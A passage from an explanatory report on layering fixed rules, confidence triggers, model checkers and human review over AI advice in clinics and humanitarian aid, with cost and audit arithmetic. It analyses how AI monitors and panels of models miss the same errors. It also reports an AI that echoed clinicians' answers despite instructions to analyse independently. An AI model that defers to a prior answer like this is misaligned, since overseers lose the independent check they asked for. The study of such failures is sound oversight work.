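Accuracy on the triage questions peaked at about 69% with six agents and fell slightly with more. Each figure is for the best arrangement the team found with that number of agents, so they are probably optimistic.

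With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the tiered system averaged 0.13 cents and 19 seconds per case, compared with 0.02 cents and 3.6 seconds for a single answer. On the triage sample, it cost 21 times as much as a single answer. At GPT-6 Astra's prices, the same number of tokens would cost 13 to 16 cents for the average case, less than the cost of ten seconds of the clinician's time.

In a separate study of how doctors' feedback affected the system, six doctors made their own decisions on 20 triage scenarios, then saw the system's reasoning and rated it. The system alone was right in 8 scenarios. With the doctors' feedback it was right in the same 8 and 4 others, but with so few scenarios the improvement could be due to chance. The doctors agreed moderately on when the system needed human oversight, but barely agreed on whether it had handled the safety risks well. The study did not test whether AI tiers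 can replace a doctor's review.

### Costs outside the price of a call

Rules cost almost nothing to run, but someone has to write and update them. Lu and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to draft the code for their rules, then ran audits and example cases and checked the code by hand. AI can shorten the drafting, but someone has to repeat the checks whenever a guideline changes.

Setting thresholds also takes staff time because, as Chaturvedi and colleagues point out, each organisation has to use its own labelled cases. If a clinician spends ten minutes on each of 300 cases, labelling takes 50 hours and costs $3,000. Repeating this after each of four model updates a year would cost $12,000 a year. That is 2.3 cents per case for the invented service with 10,000 cases a week, but $2.40 per case for a clinic with 5,000 cases a year, which is nearly the price of a review.

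Monitoring adds to the cost. Checking one output in every 100, at $3 per check, adds 3 cents per case, which is more than the cost of one model call. The service also has to record each answer along with the model version, the rules in force, the threshold and the reason for choosing it. Storing this text costs little, but staff need time to protect the records and retrieve them when someone appeals.

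### When computing cost should decide

The computing cost of rule lookups, single confidence scores and one short checking call is negligible compared with the cost of staff time. A service should choose among these checks by the errors they catch and the false alarms they raise.

A service needs to calculate whether repeated answers or panels of models are worth their cost before using them, because they can only save reviews that would otherwise take place. If a service passes just 4 of every 100 cases to people, ten answers at 2 cents each cannot save the 6 reviews needed to cover their cost, and would have to justify it by catching more errors. The number of reviews needed also depends on reviewers' pay. If reviewers earned $6 an hour, a three-minute review would cost 30 cents, and ten answers would have to save 60 reviews per 100 cases.

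Even an affordable check can be impractical because of its speed or the equipment it needs. *MultiDx* (2026) describes a diagnostic system that takes around two minutes per case even with its slowest parts switched off, which could be too slow in an emergency. At the speeds Lu and colleagues measured, a machine handling one case at a time could finish about 24 cases an hour with the discussing agents and more than 3,000 with the rules.

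A clinic with an unreliable connection could run its rules and a small model locally and use a remote model only for harder cases. If the connection failed, the service should hold those cases for a person to review rather than release them unchecked.

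## Whether the safeguards miss the same errors

Many automated checks cost less to run than a minute of a clinician's time, so a service can afford several. Each one adds safety only if it catches errors that the others miss. In the invented service, the AI adviser handles 10,000 cases a week and gets 300 wrong. Fixed limits stop 90 of those errors, along with 97 cases the adviser got right. The trigger flags 2,000 cases, including 180 errors, and reviewers correct half of the errors they see.

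When each safeguard is used alone, full review takes 500 hours and leaves 150 errors; the trigger with review takes 100 hours and leaves 210; and fixed limits take about 9 hours and also leave 210.

Suppose the limits run first and the trigger flags 20% of the 9,813 cases that remain. If it flags the same share of the remaining 210 errors as it did of all 300, which was 60%, it flags 126. Reviewers correct 63 of those in about 107 hours of work, leaving 147 errors. The combination would match full review with about a fifth of the staff time.

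That result assumes that the safeguards miss errors independently of one another. If the 180 errors that the trigger flags include all 90 that the limits already stop, it flags only 90 of the remaining 210. Reviewers correct 45 of those, leaving 165. The errors that reach reviewers may also be harder to recognise. If reviewers correct only a quarter of them, about 188 remain, 38 more than with full review.

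### Conditional catch rates

The general formula is

residual errors = E × (1 − L) × (1 − T × R)

E is the number of errors the AI makes, and L is the share that the limits stop. T is the share of the remaining errors that the trigger flags, and R is the share of those flagged errors that reviewers correct. T and R are conditional catch rates because each counts only the errors that reach that safeguard. In the example, T falls from 60% to 43% (90 of 210) when the limits and the trigger catch the same errors.

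A service that measures its safeguards separately and multiplies their miss rates will usually overestimate its safety, because some errors are harder for every safeguard to catch. Suppose half of 300 errors are easy to catch and half are hard, and each of two checks, neither influenced by the other, catches 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. Tested alone, each check catches 50%, so multiplying the miss rates gives an estimate of 75 errors that pass both. But 1% of the easy errors and 81% of the hard ones pass both, a total of 123.

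Amoei and colleagues cite a 1986 experiment that found this problem in software. It ran 27 independently written versions of a program through a million tests each. The versions failed on the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for two checks with miss rates m₁ and m₂ and a correlation ρ between their misses:

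share that both miss = m₁m₂ + ρ × √(m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂))

If one check misses 10% of errors and the other misses 5%, 0.5% of errors get past both when their misses are independent. Even a modest correlation of 0.25 between their misses raises this to about 2.1%, roughly four times the independent rate. If the first check misses every error that the second misses, 5% get past both.

### How often language models make the same mistake

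*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did accurate models from different companies. Accurate models may therefore catch fewer of one another's errors than their accuracy would suggest.

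Related safeguards are more likely to miss the same errors. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) gives miss rates for two AI-text detectors made by the same developer. The second detector missed 36% of the AI-written texts that the first had missed, but only 4% of those the first had caught. If the first missed 10% of all AI-written texts, 3.6% would pass both detectors, but multiplying the two overall miss rates would predict only 0.7%.

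Choosing a checker from another model family helps less than one might hope. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 openly available models on true and false claims, using each model's internal signals to judge which claims it accepted. With one method of reading the signals, pairing models from different families cut the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The accuracy of each model mattered at least as much as the difference between them.

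Larger panels have the same limit. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but if their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one. The panel carried about as much information as two independent judges and did no better than its best member. People often disagree about these items too, so some of the "errors" are debatable.

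Measuring how often pairs of models fail on the same problems isn't enough to predict how often a whole panel will fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models the same 330 mathematics problems. On 5.2% of the problems, every model failed, although the correlations between pairs predicted 2.3%. No vote or selection among the models' answers could have solved those problems.

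Pooling warnings works better than voting. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. A vote discards a correct answer that only one model gives, but a service that investigates every warning would keep it. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) found that the best of several AI systems caught 71 of 100 errors planted in psychology papers, and all of them together caught 93. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) reports a similar gain, from 71.6% to 83.3%. But every extra checker adds false alarms, which Litvak did not count.

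All seven errors that every system missed in Litvak's test were omissions. A person may be a better second check for omissions than another model, although Fox and colleagues report that the physicians in Biro's simulation of patient messages caught only a quarter to a third of them. People's errors are also less correlated with one another than models' errors are. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between three models' forecasting errors, and cites typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

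### Why misses coincide

The hardest cause to remove is a record that lacks an important fact, such as the lisinopril patient's potassium supplement. An interaction rule, a confidence trigger and a physician who reads the file will all miss it.

A test that shares a record with the system it checks can also overstate that system's safety. In *A Guideline-Grounded Multi-Agent Framework for Personalized Exercise Prescription*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) used an AI assessor to check exercise plans for people with cancer or stroke against a checklist drawn from the patient's structured record. The assessor found no violation in 98.5% of 400 plans, but clinicians who reviewed 80 of the plans considered only 51 (64%) free of safety concerns. Twelve of the clinicians' reviews raised matters outside the structured record, such as the risk of a fall for a patient taking fentanyl.

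A model can be confident in a wrong answer, so a deferral trigger based on confidence can miss the error. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested 34 models on 200 radiology questions and measured confidence by how consistently a model repeated its answer. When models had no reference material, 12% of their answers could have seriously harmed a patient, and about two-thirds of those answers had a confidence of at least 80%. A trigger that deferred only answers below 80% would have let them through. Adding models did not reliably help either, because all three members of a panel chose the same wrong answer on about 6% of questions.

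Reviewers who see only the AI's summary miss whatever it leaves out, and those who check only what the AI flags miss the errors it didn't flag. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulated reviews of claims for SNAP, the US food-aid programme, in which staff checked each flag but did not search the rest of the case. This was one reason the combined design failed to bring the District of Columbia below the 6% error rate at which states must start paying part of the cost.

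Staff may also review less carefully because they know another check exists. The evidence for this is indirect, but the example shows how much less careful they could be before the limits stopped reducing errors overall. If reviewers saw every case after the limits had run and still corrected half the errors, 105 would remain, compared with 150 without the limits. The limits would lose this advantage only if knowing about them lowered reviewers' catch rate from 50% to below 29%.

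### Removing one safeguard at a time

Researchers can measure what a safeguard adds by switching it off and leaving the others on. In the independent version of the example, removing the limits raises residual errors from 147 to 210. The limits therefore stop 63 errors that the other safeguards miss, although they stop 90 when they work alone.

Li and colleagues ran this kind of test on their exercise planner with 300 cancer patients.

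| Version of the planner | Plans with no detected violation |
|---|---|
| Complete | 99.0% |
| Without retrieval of clinical guidelines | 82.0% |
| Without a language model's safety review | 76.3% |
| Without the fixed rules that check and repair the plan | 62.0% |

The fixed rules contributed most, which supports setting fixed limits on anything a program can check. The three losses add up to 77 percentage points, but they are not separate contributions, because the model's safety review helps write the list of constraints that the fixed rules enforce. Removing the review therefore weakens the rules as well. Without the fixed rules, the planner did worse than a plain language model, which scored 75.8% on a sample that also included stroke patients. The assessor's checklist came from the same record as the constraints, so these scores do not show how many unsafe plans a clinician would have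 found.

*Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance* (2026) tested a system for financial decisions with its option to defer removed. The system's score for the visibility of failures fell from 0.55 to 0.50. Removing either of two other safeguards lowered the score to about 0.52, so the test does not show that deferral matters much more than those safeguards.

### Does the order matter?

Limits can run before the AI, after it or both. A check on the request can block a pregnant patient's renewal without calling the model, but it cannot catch a dose the model hasn't proposed yet. If half of the 90 errors the limits stop depended on the AI's output, running the limits only beforehand would leave about 179 errors instead of 147. Running them at that stage would save at most 187 model calls a week, or less than $4 at 2 cents each.

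The trigger can also run before the limits. If the limits then apply to every output, including those that reviewers have approved, 147 errors remain and the work takes about 108 hours. If the limits apply only to unflagged cases, they miss the 90 errors that reviewers approved by mistake, and 174 errors remain. A service should therefore apply the limits both first and last, so that no reviewer can approve a forbidden output.

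One drawback of running the limits first is that errors become rarer among the cases reviewers see, and people tend to miss more errors when errors are rare. Errors make up 9% of those cases when the trigger runs first, but 6.4% when the limits have already removed some errors.

What happens to blocked cases matters more than either choice. Refusing them outright saves the 9 hours of staff time but turns away 97 people a week whose requests were sound. Sending blocked cases to a person prevents those wrong refusals and takes about six minutes of staff time for each one prevented.

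When reviewers have more flags than they can check, the order in which they check them also affects the result. Chohlas-Wood compared risk scores, AI flags and a combination in which staff checked flagged cases first, starting with the riskiest, and then searched unflagged ones. Of 27 jurisdictions that started at or above the 6% threshold, the combination brought 26 below it, risk scores 25 and AI flags 19. Risk-based review typically cost about seven times as much as the combination. For the same staff time, reviewing all cases in order of risk generally left more errors than checking flagged cases first.

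Part of that advantage comes from the simulation's assumptions that checking a flag took 5 minutes and corrected a real error 80% of the time, while searching one part of a case took 10 minutes and succeeded half the time. The simulation also treated detection and correction as independent, so it leaves out the kind of overlap that raised the invented service's errors from 147 to 188. When Chohlas-Wood let the AI detect income and other facts that applicants had not reported, flags alone brought all 27 jurisdictions below the threshold. Better access to information could therefore reduce errors as much as adding another check.

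Park and colleagues reduced the share of errors left uncorrected from 76.7% to 60% by moving easily corrected answers up the queue, with the same risk scores and review budget.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, found that clinicians scored 85% when the AI answered first and 82% when they answered first, a difference that could be due to chance. When the AI answered second, it echoed the clinicians' answers, even though the researchers had told it to analyse each case before considering theirs. A service that wants an independent check should withhold the first answer from a model that answers second, because telling the model to ignore it may not work.

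### Auditing cases that nothing flagged

In the combined design, 7,850 of the 10,000 weekly cases reach patients without a block or a flag. They contain 84 errors if the safeguards' misses are independent and 120 if the trigger flags the errors that the limits already stop. The service cannot tell from its ordinary records which figure is right. Reviewers would correct 63 errors in the first situation and 45 in the second, but a lower count could also mean that the AI had made fewer mistakes or that reviewers had missed more of them. Someone has to audit a random sample of the unflagged cases to find out. The cases that reviewers approve need a separate sample because some errors remain in them too.

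The table gives the number of unflagged cases an audit needs if 2% of them are wrong.

| Aim | If auditors recognise every error | If auditors recognise half |
|---|---|---|
| A 95% chance of finding at least one error | 149 | 299 |
| An estimate accurate to within about 1 percentage point | 753 | About 1,520 |

If each audit took 20 minutes, 149 audits would take about 50 hours, or 4 hours a week over three months. The larger sample of 753 would take 19 hours a week. SNAP already has audits that look beyond the file. States draw a random sample of households every month, and auditors interview them again and collect new information.

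Methods that take less work can supplement random audits but can't replace them. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about a claim and its opposite, only one of which was true. If two models accept both, they share an error, which can be counted without knowing which claim is true. This count is only a minimum, because it misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. A standard method that estimates errors from how often models agree also underestimated them for most pairs of models on one dataset.

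Gorbett and colleagues also trained a program to pick out suspicious agreements. Between 31% and 48% of its top picks were shared errors, compared with 5–18% of a random sample, but it did much worse on unfamiliar data. Such a program could help a service find and fix errors, though a sample of its picks could not be used to estimate the overall rate of shared errors.

Proving that two checks fail independently takes far more cases than estimating residual errors. In a hypothetical audit by Amoei and colleagues, a clinician is wrong in 9.5% of 1,000 cases, a model in 7.5%, and both in 1.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in about 0.71%. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a model if the overlap exceeds a threshold such as 1.2 times the figure expected under independence. If the plausible range for the overlap includes that threshold, the hospital should assess more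 cases or restrict how it uses the model. At these error rates, even an independent pair would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000.

### Choosing a design

The last column of this table shows every result that is compatible with the same separately measured catch rates.

| Design | Hours a week | Errors left if misses are independent | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|
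| Fixed limits | 9 | 210 | 210 |
| Trigger with review | 100 | 210 | 210 |
| Review of everything | 500 | 150 | 150 |
| Trigger with review, then limits on unflagged cases only | 106 | 174 | 120–210 |
| Limits, then trigger with review | 107 | 147 | 120–210 |
| Limits, then review of everything else | 500 | 105 | 60–150 |

With these figures, limits followed by full review leave the fewest errors if misses are independent. A service that can pay for 107 hours but not 500 should choose limits followed by the trigger, since this design can't do worse than the trigger alone unless reviewers become less careful. Whether this design can replace full review depends on how much the safeguards' misses overlap.

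In a trial on ordinary cases, researchers would have to audit about 16,000 cases under each design to distinguish 147 residual errors per 10,000 cases from 188. They could instead collect the AI's past mistakes, establish the right answers through interviews and tests, and mix the mistakes into reviewers' queues while blocking their release. About 210 mistakes under each design would be enough, or more if reviewers differ widely.

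The trial would randomly assign reviewers to full review alone, limits with full review, or limits with a trigger. In each group with limits, only half of the reviewers would know about them, to test whether knowing makes reviewers less careful. The researchers would then run every safeguard on every mistake and record which safeguards caught it. A smaller random audit of live cases, including unflagged ones, would show whether the old mistakes still resembled those affecting patients.

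## Whether findings from clinics hold in humanitarian work

An audit depends on someone finding out later what the right answer was. A hospital can order a blood test, and SNAP's auditors can interview a household again. But an aid agency often never learns how its advice turned out, because the family has crossed a border or changed its phone number.

Humanitarian work differs from most clinical studies in other ways too. A lawyer who knows Greek asylum rules and speaks Dari is harder to find than a second radiologist. A permit may expire tomorrow, and the office that should review the case may have no internet connection. Money for staff is also shrinking. Nowak (2026), in *AllotNet*, cites preliminary figures showing that humanitarian aid from the main donor governments fell by 35.8% in 2025. Penda Health's clinics in Kenya faced some of these problems, but they had trained clinicians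 to see patients.

People who receive aid also have few ways to appeal. *Should we trust AI with humanitarian aid* (Kapila, 2026) describes two refugees in a Rohingya camp in Bangladesh. Razia wrongly lost her place on a food register but got it back within a day because a chatbot passed her problem to a person who could decide. Azmat, an elderly man, could not update his biometric record, lost his aid and had nobody to turn to.

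### Advice to displaced people

The International Rescue Committee (IRC), which helps people displaced by war and disaster, runs an information service called Signpost. Signpost has reached more than 20 million people since 2015 through websites and social media. A refugee with an expiring permit can write to a moderator, who answers her or puts her in touch with a social worker.

In early pilots, AI tools met Signpost's quality standards about 75% of the time and raised staff productivity by nearly 70%. The IRC found that a person still had to review the replies before sharing them. Signpost has published four standards for replies: they should suit someone who may be traumatised, address the person's concern in plain language, do no harm, and be honest about what the service can do. The team considered making accuracy a separate standard, but thought the four already covered some of the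 other factors it had considered. If the pilots used this framework, a reply could meet the standards despite giving a wrong office address, or fail them even if all its facts were correct.

The productivity gain also changes how many poor replies reach people. A moderator who used to answer 100 questions a week would now answer about 170, and about 42 of those drafts would be poor. If she corrected half of them, about 21 would still reach people. To know whether that is worse than before, the IRC would need to score the replies she used to write alone.

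Signpost's *A Non-Technical Explainer* describes the safeguards in an early version of the chatbot, using a man in Baghdad who asks how to get a passport:

1. A program works out whether he wants contact details, information about services or a human being. The team was still building the handover to a person.
2. The software searches almost 30,000 Signpost articles for relevant passages.
3. It adds 166 written rules, such as an instruction to admit when the articles contain no answer, and sends everything to a language model.
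4. A smaller checking model compares the draft with 58 more rules and rewrites or removes anything that breaks them. If the man mentions harming himself, the system should alert staff immediately.

Neither set of rules is a hard constraint, because a language model has to interpret each rule. Some are also loosely written, such as "never fabricate fake sources unless specifically instructed to", which would allow fabrication on request. If the passport office changed its procedure last week, an answer based on the old article could pass all 58 checks, though a moderator in Baghdad might know about the change.

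Signpost planned further safeguards for the first half of 2025. The team would study failures in the pilots to decide when the AI should answer and when it should defer to a moderator. It would also write a go/no-go test for letting the AI talk to people directly, and it aimed to automate enough of the evaluation to cut the human time spent on it by 80%. The work was less than a third complete when the team posted the plan.

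The International Rescue Committee (IRC) has since built a platform for creating AI agents that have defined roles, are limited in what they may draw on, and are monitored. It has piloted these agents in eight countries, and in some places they have dealt directly with users. In July 2026, the IRC (2026) described Signpost's AI as support for human moderators.

Published results mostly concern reach. Data.org, which helped fund the work, says in *International Rescue Committee (IRC)* that the work served 9,202 people and added eight languages, including Dari, Pashto and Hausa. Those figures do not show how many wrong answers the 58 rules and the moderators each stop. The IRC says "the jury is still out" on its current programmes.

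Solidarités International, a French aid organisation, set tighter limits on its chatbot in Lebanon. *Humanitarian organisations and affected communities* (Pierluigi, de France and Weiss) reports that it rejected generative AI for direct contact with users and chose a decision tree, in which staff write and approve every message. Such a bot cannot invent a deadline, but it also cannot help with a question that nobody foresaw, and its messages go out of date as easily as Signpost's articles. Many users still preferred it to a member of staff on certain topics, so a person is not always the better first contact.

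### Choosing who receives cash in Togo

A person who gets poor advice may be able to ask someone else, but a household left out of an aid programme usually has no other programme to apply to.

Togo launched a cash programme called Novissi in April 2020, when COVID-19 restrictions stopped many people from working. The government had no register of poor households and no time to build one. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues helped extend the programme to poor rural areas, as they describe in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (2022). The team used satellite images to identify the 100 poorest cantons, Togo's smallest administrative units. They then surveyed a sample of mobile phone users about their living standards and trained a model to predict poverty from phone records. The programme had enough money for 29% of people in these areas and aimed to pay the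 poorest.

The table converts the team's results into counts for 1,000 phone users, of whom 290 are the poorest and 290 can receive cash.

| How the programme chooses | Poorest people reached, of 290 | Poorest people missed |
|---|---|---|
| Phone records and machine learning | 136 | 154 (53%) |
| Poorest occupations | 119 | 171 (59%) |
| Poorest prefectures (larger districts) | 113 | 177 (61%) |
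| Poorest cantons | 96 | 194 (67%) |
| At random | 87 | 203 (70%) |
| Novissi's original list of informal occupations | 64 | 226 (78%) |

The phone method was the best available option and still missed more than half of the people it was meant to find. This is not unusual, as Nowak cites a 2020 review of 42 anti-poverty schemes in 25 countries, all of which missed at least 44%. In a separate simulation of a national programme, a well-calibrated formula based on household surveys would have missed 37% and phone records 50%, but the formula needed the register that Togo lacked.

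The rural programme probably missed more than 53% of the poorest, because the survey covered only phone users and people without access to a phone could not receive the money. If a fifth of the poorest had no phone, the programme would have reached about 38% of them instead of 47%. *Poverty Mapping* (2026) describes the same problem in Afghanistan. The measure of who was poor was also an estimate, from a formula that explained about half of the variation in household consumption. When the model or the phone records were about 18 months old, the method lost so much accuracy that it was barely better than choosing by district.

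Human review of each decision would have added little here. The programme had 154,238 registrants, so ten minutes on each would have taken about 25,700 hours, or 13 people working for a year. A reviewer with only the phone records could not have identified who was poor any better than the model did. Doing better would have required a visit or a call to someone who knew the family.

Appeals could bring in that missing knowledge. But while a patient can point out that her record leaves out a potassium supplement, a farmer cannot easily dispute a score built from the pattern of his phone calls. Novissi had a toll-free complaints number, but many rural households had no score to contest because they did not apply or could not register.

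Appeals take staff time, and when the budget is fixed, each household that wins one also takes a place from another. Suppose the programme held back 29 of its 290 places for appeals. The phone method would fill the other 261 and reach about 123 of the poorest. If local committees awarded 80% of the remaining 29 places correctly, they would reach another 23, for a total of 146 instead of 136. That gain depends on the poorest people appealing, so the programme would probably have to send staff to find them.

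### A queue that may not reject anyone

Nowak's AllotNet, published in November 2026, tries to keep refusals out of the software's hands. Its governing rule is that the system may build a queue for human review but may not reject anyone by itself. It works in four stages:

1. A written formula turns a household's answers about food, income, shelter and disability into scores on seven ethical criteria.
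2. A small model, trained on people's choices in imaginary aid dilemmas, supplies the weight of each criterion.
3. Another model predicts how the household would fare under different aid packages, such as monthly cash for six months.
4. A planner ranks pairs of household and package by how much weighted need each dollar would remove, until it has used the budget. A person then reviews the queue, and can veto a choice or change the weights.

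Nowak tested the model on a synthetic population with known moral preferences, generating 104 million responses and checking whether the model could recover those preferences. The model passed all 16 checks, though Nowak concedes that two were weaker than their titles suggest. This is good evidence that the software can find a pattern planted in the data, but no evidence that real families would be better off, because Nowak has not trained the model on any real choices.

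AllotNet's scores agreed fairly closely with a standard measure of food consumption on three real household surveys, and weakly on a fourth that lacked income data. But food consumption is one of the inputs to the score, so some agreement was inevitable.

The rule against rejection also protects people less when aid has a fixed budget, because putting one family at the top of the queue pushes another below the point where the money runs out. Medicare's contractors, by contrast, can approve one injection without refusing another patient's. If staff in Togo had used the phone scores to rank a queue and approved every case from the top, they would have stopped after 290 files. The other 710, which included 154 of the poorest people, would have gone unopened, and those people would have missed out on aid without anyone rejecting them.

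Ranking families by need removed per dollar can place a family that is expensive to help below one that needs less. Nowak acknowledges that the resulting queue differs from a ranking by need. An agency that adopts the rule should therefore require staff to review a random sample of families below the cut-off, and keep some money for those they find in need.

### Money released before a disaster

In anticipatory action, an aid organisation agrees in advance what it will do if a forecast crosses a threshold, and a donor agrees to pay. This kind of trigger starts the work, unlike a deferral trigger. People make their judgments months earlier, when they choose the threshold, places and actions. Many triggers are plain rules about rainfall or river levels, but some use AI. Pierluigi and colleagues describe flood indicators that the charity GiveDirectly uses to send cash in Bangladesh and Nigeria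 before the water arrives.

Acting early is worthwhile when

chance that the disaster comes × harm prevented > cost of acting

If three in five activations come before a real disaster, each of those three must prevent harm worth at least 1.7 times the cost of an activation for the system to break even. False activations waste money and can damage trust, but even the right threshold will produce some.

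IFRC's *Pilot phase Review* (2025) covers a scheme in which the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies funds small early-action plans. By June 2025, the scheme had approved 21 plans, and five had gone into action. The hazard arrived in three of those five cases (Kazakhstan, Nigeria and Greece) but not in Nepal or Djibouti. With only five cases, the true share of activations followed by the hazard could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 95%. In two of the three cases where the hazard arrived, action began much closer to the event than planned.

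In the Djibouti activation, staff worked around a slow funding system to act on a forecast that turned out to be wrong. The flood forecast reached its threshold on 14 November 2023, and the Red Crescent society gave notice the next day. The federation's money took another seven days to arrive. Staff used the society's own funds to start work on 16 November and finished on the 23rd, but the predicted flood peak never came. Waiting for the transfer would have avoided much of the waste, but in a real flood it could have left people without help when the water rose.

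Pakistan had the opposite problem in September 2025, when severe floods struck but the existing plan's threshold was never met. The plan covered the Kabul River basin, and much of the damage in Khyber Pakhtunkhwa came from cloudbursts and flash floods outside the chosen areas. A broader plan did reach its thresholds on two other rivers in late August, but the federation had not given final approval. The German Red Cross and Germany's foreign office were able to fund the work anyway. Human discretion made up for the missing approval, but it did not help the places that neither plan covered.

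The federation's review recommends stating whether staff may act when the formal trigger has not been met, who may decide, and what information they need. Discretion can also change the size of a response. In Ethiopia, specialists helped agencies interpret an uncertain drought forecast, which led to a split activation that released money in stages, according to the Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Predicting drought related food insecurity in Ethiopia*.

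Discretion matters most where people can interfere with the trigger. Colombia's plan for people fleeing armed conflict relies partly on official documents. Armed groups can get officials to delay or suppress these documents, so a missing one may indicate greater danger.

### What aid organisations ask of reviewers

Written expectations for AI in humanitarian work are now fairly demanding. The UN refugee agency (UNHCR) uses AI to sort and route refugees' enquiries in Asia and the Pacific, but its *CareLine* states that UNHCR staff still make all decisions affecting individuals. Pierluigi and colleagues want people to be able to reach a humanitarian worker whenever a request concerns a right, protection or a sensitive situation. The Humanitarian Leadership Academy's *AI & human-in-the-loop in the humanitarian sector*, a May 2026 guide, tells organisations to decide in advance where review must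 happen, name a person accountable for each decision, record every override and let affected people contest the result. *SAFE AI*, a governance framework for the sector, adds impact assessments and technical checks before launch.

Most of this is non-binding guidance. Nowak points out that the EU's legal duties on benefit decisions apply to a charity only when it acts for a public authority. The Academy reports that 75% of humanitarian practitioners regularly use AI at work, while fewer than a quarter of organisations have a formal policy. ICTworks' *Harnessing AI for Humanitarian Impact* (2026) found promising examples, including Signpost's quality process, but no shared standards connecting them. LSE (2026) found a similar gap between practice and governance, and warned that this gap is especially risky for ACCORD, a centre whose information on countries of origin is used in asylum decisions.

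Mahanta and Johnson's *Beyond the algorithm* describes three errors made by GANNET, a tool that summarises reports about a crisis. After the March 2025 earthquake in Myanmar, it took in government propaganda that resembled ordinary news. It cited a UNICEF appeal but drew the information from a similar document about Cameroon. It also merged Gaza and the West Bank into one account, which hid how severe conditions in Gaza were.

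Human reviewers found all three errors. In Myanmar, the reviewers belonged to a local information unit that knew which outlets to distrust. The organisation that built GANNET now recommends deeper review for outputs that affect how aid is allocated and lighter review for background information. However, its account lists only errors that reviewers caught and doesn't estimate how many they missed.

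### When there are too few experts

Requiring expert review of every reply can leave some people without help. Suppose a helpline receives 1,000 questions a week, its moderators can review 600 AI drafts, and a quarter of the drafts are inadequate, as in Signpost's early pilots. If every reply needs review, 400 people get no reply. If the service sends those 400 drafts unreviewed, 300 people get adequate answers and 100 get poor ones. Sending them does more good than harm if a poor answer hurts someone less than three times as much as an adequate one helps.

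Supporters of this argument say that a right to healthcare or assistance includes being able to get it. They propose that a public authority test and certify an AI system first, so that a village without a doctor could still use it.

Critics reply that refugees and poor patients would then get less protection than wealthier people would accept. They cannot meaningfully consent when the alternative is nothing, and they are the least able to recover from a mistake. The shortage of reviewers is also partly a funding decision, and a system that appears to work without them makes further cuts easier. Certification doesn't fully answer these objections, because a test in the capital cannot detect that three households share a particular family's phone.

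Both sides can be right about different questions. A wrong opening time wastes someone's trip, and an unreviewed answer is usually better than silence. But an asylum seeker who is given the wrong appeal deadline could lose the right to stay, and one such error could outweigh many useful replies. For questions like hers, the service should give her the name of a person to contact, even if she has to wait. The reviewer doesn't always have to be a scarce specialist. The Academy's guide recommends matching reviewers to decisions, and a local moderator may be the best person to notice that an office has closed.

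### Which clinical findings carry over

Reviewers are most useful when they have information the AI lacks. This is the best-supported finding from clinics and child welfare, and it applies even more strongly in humanitarian work. The Myanmar unit knew its local media, just as Allegheny's call workers knew the family's history. But a reviewer who relies on the same out-of-date article as the AI will miss the same error.

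Automation bias probably occurs in humanitarian work too, since it has appeared in several kinds of work and the Academy warns of it when people are under pressure. Its strength among moderators and aid workers is unknown. The mathematics of queues applies wherever cases arrive unevenly.

Error catch rates and confidence thresholds from clinics do not transfer to humanitarian work. How often a specialist catches errors is a poor guide to how often a moderator will, because the moderator may never hear what happened to the person she advised. A confidence threshold set on English questions could fail on questions in Hausa. The insurers' rule that only people may refuse doesn't transfer either, because aid budgets are fixed.

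A field study at a service like Signpost could replace some of these guesses with measurements. Researchers would randomly assign non-urgent questions to a moderator working alone, an AI draft with human review, or a direct AI answer with an easy way to reach a person. Two weeks later, interviewers would ask each person, in their own language, what they did and whether it worked. A local lawyer or caseworker would determine what the right answer had been when the question was asked. To distinguish a 5% rate of harmful errors from 8%, researchers would need to reach about 1,060 people in each group. If half could not be found, the study would have to start with twice as many. Researchers would also have to search hardest for people who stopped replying, since they may include those whom the advice failed.

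The equivalent for cash programmes is to visit a random sample of households that received nothing, including those without phones. For disaster triggers, it is to record every flood in the covered areas and what staff wanted to do before they knew whether a flood would occur.
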